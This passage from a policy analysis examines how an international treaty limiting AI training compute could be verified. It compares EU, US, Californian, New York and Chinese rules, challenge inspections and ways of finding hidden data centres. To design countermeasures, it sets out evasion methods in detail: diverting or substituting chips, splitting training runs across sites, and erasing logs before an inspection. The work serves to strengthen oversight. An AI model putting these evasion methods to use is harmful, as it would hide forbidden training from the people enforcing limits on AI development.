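Site monitors cannot cover these chips, though seals or tracking devices might. Most of the chips will arrive, but if 1 per cent of those moved in a quarter go missing, 200 are lost, over twelve times the number in an exempt cluster. At 40 per cent utilisation, those 200 chips could exceed the limit for further training of an existing model in 15 days and complete a forbidden training run for a new model in about five months. If the same number went missing every quarter, there would be 800 missing chips after a year, and they could complete such a run in 37 days.

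The 200 lost chips are only 0.02 per cent of the million in total, so inspectors who picked chips from the register at random would have to look for about 15,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If they picked only from chips that had moved, 299 would be enough. Better still, they could check every arrival, because 20,000 a quarter is only about 220 a day worldwide, far fewer than the number of parcels that warehouses scan.

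Reporting transfers quickly matters as much as reporting them completely. If 200 chips go missing just after a quarterly update and nobody notices until the next one, they can perform 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the limit for modifying an existing model. If the receiving site must confirm arrival within a day of the due date, the search begins on the eleventh day.

### Rotation, late arrival, substitution and false scrapping

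Rotation means moving chips between inspections so that the same chips are counted at two sites. Suppose an operator declares 5,000 H100s at each of two sites but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors count the first site on Monday and the second on Friday, the operator could truck 1,000 chips from the first to the second in between, and both counts would match the declaration. Comparing serial numbers would reveal this if the identifiers are hard to fake. Freezing movement at both sites works even if they are easy to fake, because the operator can't load more than 30 racks in an hour.

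Chips that arrive late may have been used along the way. If 500 H100s take thirty days over a five-day journey, they could do 4 × 10²³ FLOP in the other twenty-five. The sender and the technical body should agree on a latest arrival date for each route, and the carrier should report any delay at once, as in nuclear safeguards. Customs offices often hold up legitimate shipments, so a delay alone is weak evidence of misuse. Intact seals on the crates would clear most innocent carriers, and inspectors could visit a shipment that had stopped moving.

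An owner might substitute chips, for example by keeping working H100s and sending the same number of broken ones with copied labels. The receiving site can detect this by switching the chips on, having each one sign a message with its secret key, and running a short speed test. As with log entries, a sample of 59 would probably catch a substitution that affects one chip in twenty, provided the inspectors choose which chips to test. If the owner has extracted keys from the real chips, the speed test and a close look at the hardware matter more than the signature.

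False scrapping is when an owner claims to have destroyed chips that still work. The MIRI draft's destruction certificate is the right remedy if a witness reads the chips' identifiers before they are shredded. Inspectors should also try to switch on a sample of the supposedly dead chips and ask the owner to explain any that work. They could also compare failure rates between sites. If similar sites scrap 3 per cent of their chips a year and a site with 10,000 chips scraps 5 per cent, its operator has 200 extra failures to explain. A bad batch or a broken cooling system might be the cause, and the maker's repair records would help to confirm it.

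### Moving the work instead of the chips

A state can obey all of these rules and still shift its training to another country by using chips there over a network. The chips stay in their racks and their serial numbers match the register, but a remote customer decides what they compute. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing power wasn't an export, because nothing was shipped to the customer.

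The MIRI draft deals with this partly by having the chips monitored wherever they are. A company from a country outside the treaty could rent chips in a member country, but the training limits and inspections would still apply to its work. Scher and colleagues say a tougher version could ban such rentals. They also rely on remote access to make consolidation tolerable, because a laboratory that had to move its servers to a declared site could keep using them over the internet.

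Trained models are harder to contain than chips. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 800 gigabytes and could be sent abroad in 11 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits a second. Moving the chips that trained it would require 14 days' notice, even if the new site were across the road. The American rule of November 2026 focuses less on models than on chips. It removed an export control on model weights, the parameters of a trained model, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that no one enforced.

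Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, then watching that data centre closely. Bandwidth limits would help by slowing any attempt to move the weights out. At 100 kilobits a second, the lowest cap mentioned earlier, copying the same model out over the network would take two years.

An operator could exceed the training limit for a new model undetected by splitting the training between sites. If it used 6 × 10²³ FLOP at one site, then moved the partly trained model to another and used the same amount again, each site's log would show a run below the limit, but the total would be above it. The treaty could require operators to give notice before moving a partly trained model between sites, and to provide a record of all the computation already used to train it. Inspectors at the second site would then add the computation done there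 to the recorded total.

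## Exceptions in laws now in force

European and American laws now in force use training compute to decide which developers must report on their models. Legislators had to settle what triggers a report, who is exempt and what happens in an emergency, but they paid much less attention to the chips themselves. No current law forbids a training run because of its size or requires inspectors to count AI chips.

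### The European threshold

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as amended in July 2026, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That is ten times the training compute at which the MIRI draft would forbid a new model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, so a developer that stays just under it may still face these duties.

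The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will pass it. Developers normally learn this before they reach the threshold because, as the Act explains in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, training takes a lot of planning and they allocate the compute in advance. A company that has reserved 100,000 H100s for a month can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the size of its run. If the two weeks started only when the run passed the threshold, those chips would do another 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the deadline, bringing the run to almost six times the threshold.

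The run does not need approval. In its notice, the developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the heavier duties apply. As with the nuclear exemption in paragraph 37, the authority at least knows what it is exempting.

The European Commission can change the threshold as technology changes. Its *Recital 111* gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as example reasons, but these may call for opposite changes. Better algorithms let a smaller run produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Cheaper computation brings more developers above 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it if the purpose is to pick out the most advanced models. A treaty meant to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would have only the reason to lower it.

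### Modifying another company's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use up to 10²⁵ FLOP without taking on those duties. The MIRI limit for further training of an existing model is 10²³ FLOP, a hundredth of that amount.

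The fraction is sensible for its purpose, because thousands of companies fine-tune models for customer service or translation, and the Commission would learn very little from hearing about each one. But if three companies modify the same model in turn, each using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, together they almost double the compute behind it, and on a literal reading none of them crosses the threshold. The running total suggested earlier for the MIRI draft would fix this, with each company passing the total on to the next along with the model.

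Shrinking a model is less useful as a way to avoid the obligations. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a smaller variant still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from did.

### Research and military work

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, development and prototyping before a system or model is released, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*. The same exclusion would make a treaty that banned large training runs ineffective, because all the initial training happens before release. It does less harm in the AI Act, which mainly regulates products on the market.

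The exception is still hard to reconcile with the two-week notice, which can fall due while the model is only half trained. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. That works for a company that intends to sell the model in Europe, but it is less clear what happens if a company keeps the model for its own staff. One argument is that internal use counts as putting the model into service, so the Act applies unless the model's sole purpose is scientific research. A model that writes the company's commercial software would fail that test, but one that only designs experiments might pass, even if the experiments were about building a better model.

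Another exclusion covers AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies whatever type of body does the work, so a private contractor can use it too. A company that sells the same system to an army and a bank can't rely on the exclusion for the bank's use. Police and intelligence work is harder to classify. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, points out that national security is difficult to separate from public security in practice.

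The MIRI draft keeps military chips on the register, but the European exclusion takes military AI systems out of the Act altogether. This costs EU governments little, because the Act was never meant to help them measure each other's armed forces. Negotiators who copied the clause into a compute treaty would repeat the Soviet argument about coastal defence tanks.

### The emergency derogation in Article 46

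The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against its safety requirements, before anyone sells or uses a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Article 46, in the text that the Future of Life Institute publishes, lets national authorities allow a specific high-risk system into use for a limited period before the assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. This exception concerns the assessment of AI systems, so it is not the kind of emergency exception a compute treaty would need.

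The European Commission's *Recital 130* says that police and civil protection authorities may put a specific system into service in urgent, duly justified situations. Article 46 lets them ask for permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

This works for a system that searches drone pictures for flood victims, for example, because officials can switch it off and delete its output. A late refusal couldn't undo an emergency training run in the same way. Article 46 also doesn't waive any duty that depends on FLOP. For now it waives very little, because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

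For general-purpose models, the regulator holds the emergency power. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how the Commission conducts evaluations and proceedings, lets it order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. The article on these measures sets no expiry date, unlike the Director-General's thirty-day power in the MIRI draft. The Commission can use this power only to restrict a model, so developers can't use it as a way to train a larger one.

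### What the Commission may look at

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 are exempt from full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

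*Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate a model when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The implementing regulation lets evaluators request access to items including source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access can extend to everything the developer's own employees can reach.

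This is more access than any American regulator can demand under the laws described below, and more than many of the inspection schemes discussed earlier would need. But it is access to a model, which may be hosted in a different building from the one where the developer trained it. Article 92 contains no right to count chips or to search for undeclared data centres.

Under one provision, the Commission may require the developer to turn off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. This keeps the developer from learning the test questions and preparing the model for them. But it would also leave a gap in the workload log, which would cause trouble for a compute inspector. If the EU ever joined a compute treaty, the evaluators would have to keep their own sealed record of chip time and give the inspectors the total.

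So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, and went to developers the Commission hasn't named. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

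The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, so that it need not rely on what developers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It still prefers informal "technical compliance dialogues" and describes its formal powers as a fallback for when these aren't enough. Such dialogues are a reasonable way to improve a cooperative company's paperwork, but they would not establish whether an uncooperative company had trained a model in secret.

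### The American cluster rule, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly required companies to report large computing clusters, even those never used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied this rule to any cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and fast connections between its machines. The owner had to report the cluster's location and total capacity. A separate rule covered training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

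The two numbers fit together. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster exactly at the limit would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The government would therefore have heard about any single data centre able to finish a reportable run within a month. But the order counted each data centre separately, so at 16-bit speeds, an owner with 60,000 H100s in each of two data centres would have exceeded the limit in total and still had nothing to report. The order also gave nobody the right to visit a data centre.

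In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. No federal rule has replaced it, though the government collects some similar information through the chip export controls described earlier.

### California and New York

States have passed laws that regulate models. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by splitting one run into several, which a literal reading of the MIRI draft would allow.

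The law applies once a developer has begun training such a model, and some duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Mayer Brown, 2025). This limit spares start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger because a new company with rich investors can buy 100,000 chips before it earns anything.

New York's RAISE Act, amended in 2026 to resemble California's law, uses the same threshold. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Act exempts companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The exemption for hosts matters most for inspection, because the company that owns the data centre is often best placed to say how many chips a customer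 used and for how long, and neither state's reporting rules are aimed at it.

Developers must publish a report on a new model by the time they release it, which may be months after training ended. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information in the statement changes materially, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Moving the chips that trained the model to another state wouldn't require a new filing unless the statement covered them.

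Both states also require developers to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger, and New York allows 72 hours. Reportable incidents involve harm or loss of control, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring somebody. A fire that destroyed a data centre's logs wouldn't normally count. Nuclear safeguards are much stricter and require a special report for a hole in a wall.

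### The White House accord and bills in Congress

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. The companies promise four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

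The outside auditor is the part of the accord closest to inspection. But the accord doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or prescribe a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, for instance whether the company would notice a model hacking into other systems. An auditor may not need to know how many chips the company has to do this well. A company could also leave the accord without breaking any law, and companies that never signed it have made no commitments under it.

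Congress has passed no general law on advanced AI since then. On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would use the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill introduced in July would have barred states from adding new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would still apply.

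The rewrite may also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These requirements would address the problem, raised earlier, of inference that speeds up AI research without counting as training.

Trump signed a law on 3 December that speeds up permits for energy projects. It also requires new data centres to plan how they will pay for the extra electricity demand or build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law is meant to protect household bills, but it could also help inspectors find large data centres. 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, and an inspector could use a plan for that much power to decide where to look.

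### Six sets of rules compared

China regulates generative AI according to how it is used. Under its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, companies must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures do not cover services that are not offered to the public in mainland China. They also set no compute threshold for filing, so a company could train a very large model for internal use without filing.

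| Rule | What triggers notice | Who is exempt | Emergencies | Moving training or chips | Inspection of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, reached or expected | Military systems; research before release | Waiver for high-risk systems; Commission can block a model | One-third rule for modified models; none for chips | Access to infrastructure hosting a known model |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | Smaller clusters, counted by data centre | No rule | Owners reported clusters they acquired | None |
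| California SB 53 | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Smaller models; fewer duties below $500 million revenue | Incident report in 15 days or 24 hours | Later training counts; none for chips | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Release of a model above 10²⁶ FLOP; disclosure statement | Users and hosts of others' models | Incident report in 72 hours | New statement if the model changes owner | None |
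| White House accord | None set by law | Companies that didn't sign | No special rule | No rule | Auditor checks safety controls |
| China's interim measures | Launch of certain public services | Services not offered to the public | No rule based on compute | No rule for chips | No specific right |

The European, Californian and New York thresholds all rely on the developer's own count of its compute. The 2023 order's threshold for training runs did too, and the FRONTIER Act's would. The order's cluster rule also relied on what the owner reported, but officials could have compared that with sales records, because a cluster's peak speed depends only on the number and type of its chips.

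A count of FLOP is harder to check. Suppose a company trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, the total is 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the company must notify the Commission. At 38 per cent, it is 9.7 × 10²⁴ and the presumption doesn't apply. The company's engineers would know the utilisation, but an official with only an invoice for the chips would have to ask for the training logs.

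## Finding abuse across all the exceptions

Most records in a compute treaty, including a company's own count of its FLOP, are hard to check on their own. Inspectors can check a record more easily by comparing it with others, such as electricity bills, shipping papers and emergency notices. They need these comparisons because an operator can combine exceptions that are each harmless alone.

### How exceptions combine

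Suppose a river floods a declared data centre, and the operator moves 1,280 H100s to a temporary site under the emergency rule. The chips belong to a medical project with an approved carve-out. The temporary site doesn't confirm their arrival, so the transfer record shows them as in transit for ten days. If they were running for those ten days, they could have done 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, more than four times the MIRI draft's limit for further training of an existing model.

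Three officials could each review this case and find nothing wrong. The emergencies official can confirm that there was a flood, the exemptions official has the project's approval on file, and the transfers official sees a late lorry in a flooded region. Each exception can also excuse gaps or oddities in the records kept for another. There is no workload log because the chips were on the road, and the temporary site used a lot of electricity because of the emergency.

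Exceptions can also add up without overlapping. The table shows what one country might do in a 90-day quarter.

| Source of unmonitored computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Unexplained chip time at declared sites | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 200 H100s that arrive 25 days late | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| Ten emergencies, each at the suggested cap of 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Ten exempt clusters of 16 H100s | 4.9 × 10²³ |
| Total | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

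No single line reaches the limit for a new model, but the total does. This is a worst case, because the developer would have to move a partly trained model between these places and would lose some efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest setting each threshold at half the overall one. That works for two kinds of violation, but with four kinds each threshold would have to be a quarter of the overall one.

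A treaty could prevent most overlaps by allowing each chip only one exception at a time. Chips in transit would have to stay off, and chips running under an emergency rule couldn't do exempt training. Honest operators would lose little. For example, a hospital whose software moves to another site after a fire needs inference, which the treaty permits anyway.

### Joining the records

To enforce that rule, the inspectorate needs a ledger in which it can look up any chip at any hour. The register, transfer notices, workload logs, emergency notices and destruction certificates should all contain serial numbers and times, so a computer can join them. Every chip-hour then belongs in one column:

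total chip-hours = logged work + idle + switched off + in transit + awaiting destruction + unexplained

For 10,000 chips over 30 days, the total is 7.2 million chip-hours. If the same chip-hour appears in two columns, for example as logged work and as transit, one of the records is wrong.

Power readings are a good test of the ledger because they can come from the electricity company instead of the operator. At 700 watts each, the 1,280 chips from the flooded hall need about 0.9 megawatts. If the temporary site's consumption rises by that much on the third day, the chips are probably running there rather than still in transit.

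The draft by Scher and colleagues assigns this job to an Information Consolidation division within the technical body. The body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, unfiltered. Each government can then combine the records itself, and the body would find it hard to hide an awkward finding. But the two governments would also learn in detail about every other member's AI capacity, which those members may not like.

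### Which patterns should trigger a visit

Honest operators will also produce overlaps. Imagine 500 declared data centres, each with one three-day emergency and four ten-day shipments a year, and with exempt projects running a tenth of the time. An emergency touches a given shipment if the shipment begins within a window of about 13 days. The chance that an emergency overlaps with one of the four is therefore about:

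4 × 13 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.14

That makes about 71 overlaps a year between an emergency and a shipment, about seven of which would also coincide with exempt work. An inspectorate could visit all seven but probably not all 71.

The true numbers would be higher, because floods and fires cause shipments. The order of events therefore matters more than the overlap. A shipment that left a week before a fire needs more explanation than one that left after it.

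| Pattern | Possible innocent cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Power use rises at a site while its new chips are still listed as in transit | Late paperwork | Visit within a day |
| An emergency, a transfer and exempt work involve the same chips | A real disaster | Visit, and ask the fire service or power company about the cause |
| Chips or large amounts of data move shortly before an emergency | A storm forecast or a routine move | Check forecasts and fault records, then visit if they don't explain it |
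| Several exempt clusters share an owner and are busy at the same hours | A university with many departments | Ask for an explanation and visit a sample |
| A site reports many short emergencies | Old equipment | Install separate meters |

### What twenty visits can find

Some abuses will leave no pattern in the records, so inspectors also need to make random visits. Suppose a country has 500 exempt sites and owners are abusing five of them. The chance that 20 random visits include at least one of the five is:

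1 − (480 × 479 × 478 × 477 × 476) ÷ (500 × 499 × 498 × 497 × 496) ≈ 18.5%

The fraction is the chance that all five are among the 480 sites nobody visits. Inspectors would need 225 visits for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The formula for sampling logs gives 299 because it assumes the same site can be picked twice, which inspectors won't do. At 20 visits a year, 225 visits would take more than eleven years. An exempt cluster can complete a forbidden modification of an existing model in 73 days.

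These figures assume that inspectors recognise abuse whenever they visit an abused site. If they recognise it only half the time, 20 visits have about a 10 per cent chance of success.

Prior information greatly improves the chance of finding abuse. If the joined records produce a list of 50 suspicious sites that includes four of the five abused ones, 20 visits to sites on the list have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one, and 26 visits are enough for 95 per cent. Even a poor list helps, since 20 visits still have a 40 per cent chance if the list contains only one of the five.

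But owners will learn what puts a site on the list and try to stay off it. The inspectorate should therefore make some visits at random. If it made 15 visits from the better list and five elsewhere, its chance of finding an abused site would fall from 88 to about 77 per cent, but no owner could count on a year without a visit.

The MIRI draft allows twenty challenge inspections in each country per year. These require credible information, so inspectors couldn't use them for random visits. Random checks on exempt sites would need a separate right of access, which the draft doesn't provide.

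### Challenge inspections in the MIRI draft

Under Article X, any party may request a challenge inspection, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The accused state then has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Meanwhile, other governments may keep the site under surveillance, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and the technical body helps maintain lists of inspectors in advance.

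The weakest part is the requirement for consensus, which lets either the United States or China block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. A government could do this without voting no by repeatedly asking for more evidence, because the draft sets no deadline for the decision.

Delay alone could defeat the inspection. If the accuser first asks for an explanation under Article XI, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. With the 24 hours for access, the delay could reach six days, long enough for 10,000 H100s to do 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit for a new model.

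In the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, an operator could hardly disconnect 1,250 servers and get them past watched exits, but it could stop a training run in seconds and erase the files well before the inspectors arrived. Challenge inspections therefore work best against undeclared data centres, where the presence of the chips is itself a violation, and worst against abused exemptions, where the chips are legal and inspectors have to show what they were used for.

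Watching the exits also works only if someone is at the site when the notice arrives. Inspectors who live in the country could get there first. The treaty could also forbid deletion from the moment of notice and require the operator to send hashes of its logs within an hour. If inspectors later found that files were missing, they would have proof of a violation, even if they couldn't tell what the files had contained.

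Baker and colleagues note that a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a violation, as it does in nuclear non-proliferation. Under the MIRI draft, a veto is a lawful vote, but a treaty could treat a state that vetoes an inspection of itself as having refused the inspection.

### Challenge inspections in other treaties

The IAEA, the chemical weapons inspectors and the states that signed the Vienna Document on military exercises also have rights of access at short notice.

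| Agreement | Time until access | Who can stop the inspection | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours at a site inspectors are already visiting | No vote; the agency decides | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 hours' notice before inspectors enter the country, then up to 108 hours | Three-quarters of the Executive Council | None |
| Vienna Document | 36 hours until inspectors may enter the country | No vote | Three per state |
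| MIRI draft | 24 hours after the Council's decision | Either the United States or China | 20 per state |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. On a council of two, the same rule would let the accuser decide alone. Each power could then inspect any site it named in the other's territory, up to 20 times a year. Both would dislike this and suspect the other of looking for secrets, but inspections would no longer require the accused's consent.

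The chemical deadlines are too slow for computing. Inspectors may wait 120 hours between the notice and full access, and in that time 10,000 H100s could do 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chemicals often leave traces that survive such a delay, whereas a finished training run may leave only files. The IAEA's two-hour rule suits data centres better, because inspectors already on site could see another hall before the operator had time to clear it.

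No state requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention from 1997, when it took effect, to 2025. As reports of chemical attacks in Syria mounted, governments relied instead on fact-finding missions and a separate investigation team. The possibility of an inspection may still have deterred some violations, but nobody knows how one would work against a state that resisted.

The IAEA did invoke its similar right to a special inspection in 1993, when it demanded access to two sites in North Korea after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the demand exposed the problem but did not solve it.

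States used Vienna Document inspections far more freely, carrying out dozens a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The small annual allowance of inspections probably helped, because a government that uses its allowance every year isn't accusing anyone. An AI treaty could similarly allow a few short-notice inspections without requiring an allegation.

### The Uppsala study and automatic triggers

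In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University during a two-day research event in April 2026.

In bilateral treaties, 95 per cent of the mechanisms relied on the two states inspecting each other, and about 5 per cent used inspectors from an institution. In multilateral treaties, 47 per cent used institutional inspectors. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The MIRI draft combines the two models by creating a technical body and also letting the United States and China run their own inspections.

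The database also contains ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and other intelligence equipment, and seven not to conceal activities from them. All seventeen are in bilateral treaties. The MIRI draft includes both in an agreement meant for the whole world, which would be new.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have historically avoided challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator. They therefore propose continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection of the site, without a government having to accuse anyone.

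Agreeing on the triggers in advance is well suited to the main weakness in the MIRI draft, because neither of the two powers could then veto an inspection when a particular result embarrassed it. The evidence for the explanation about patrons is weaker. The published summary gives no figures for it, and governments may also have stayed silent because they feared exposing their intelligence sources, provoking an inspection in return, or finding nothing.

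They leave calibrating the triggers to future work. This is hard because a sensitive trigger would send inspectors to every flooded data centre, while an operator that knew the exact formula could stay just below the threshold. The treaty could fix the types of evidence and the number of visits but leave the precise settings to the technical body, which would change them without notice.

This analysis also needs people who can recognise a disguised training run, and an inspectorate paying ordinary international salaries would have trouble keeping them. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000–3 million.

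### How large a hidden site could inspectors find?

All the checks on declared records miss a data centre that appears in none of them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect undeclared data centres or forbidden training, grouped by the cooperation they require:

- A government can use five without the suspected state's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
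- Three require access to the state's data centres, chip factories or AI developers.
- Two require changes to hardware, so that chips report their location or signal a forbidden use.

Wasil and colleagues say that none of the ten methods is foolproof and that governments should combine them so that one covers another's gaps. For example, an owner might hide a building from satellites but still have to buy chips and cooling equipment.

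Scher and colleagues rate how much several sources would help foreign governments find sites of different sizes. The ratings are judgements rather than test results. A dash means they list no use.

| Source | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 100 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Electricity data | Very useful | Very useful | – | – | – |
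| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Black-market monitoring | – | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use | Some use |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why satellite detection stops working below about 10,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off some 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers, but fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small looks odd, because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have one. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre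 container with ordinary air conditioning.

Their threshold relies on one open-source project, which used software to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper pictures and other evidence. The search is harder if an owner hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

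Electricity data distinguishes AI sites less well than the table suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also draw steady power day and night. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting sites with unusually high consumption, including aluminium smelters, to make sure nobody has converted them. Such visits are manageable for large sites, but a site with a hundred H100s uses only about as much power as a medium-sized business, and there are millions of those.

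Scher and Thiergart add that more efficient chips will make power an even weaker clue, and that many existing data centres already have enough power to run part of a distributed project. A building that has always used 10 megawatts won't attract attention when someone replaces its ordinary servers with AI chips.

Supplier records can reveal smaller holdings. The research group Epoch AI used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, but it isn't very reassuring, because a million H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes at 40 per cent utilisation.

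Most of those chips probably belong to ordinary companies that never published their purchases, and an inspectorate with the manufacturers' sales records could trace many more. But knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal its location. Epoch AI matched only 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings.

A hidden site just too small for satellites to detect would still have more than 600 times as many chips as an exempt cluster. Governments can therefore search for the largest hidden sites from outside, but enforcing a limit of 16 chips depends on sales records and people willing to talk.

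### Whistleblowers and interviews

The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who know about the project. If each person has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, a team of 20 has an 18 per cent chance of exposure and a team of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. If a government chooses loyal people and each person's chance falls to 0.1 per cent, a team of 300 has a 26 per cent chance of exposure.

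Article X of the MIRI draft tries to make reporting safer by forbidding retaliation against whistleblowers or their families, voiding any contract that would keep them silent, and offering them asylum. Scher and colleagues say that nuclear safeguards lack comparable protection, so an informant depends on the laws of the government they are accusing. Asylum for people with secret knowledge has precedents, including a 1992 US law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

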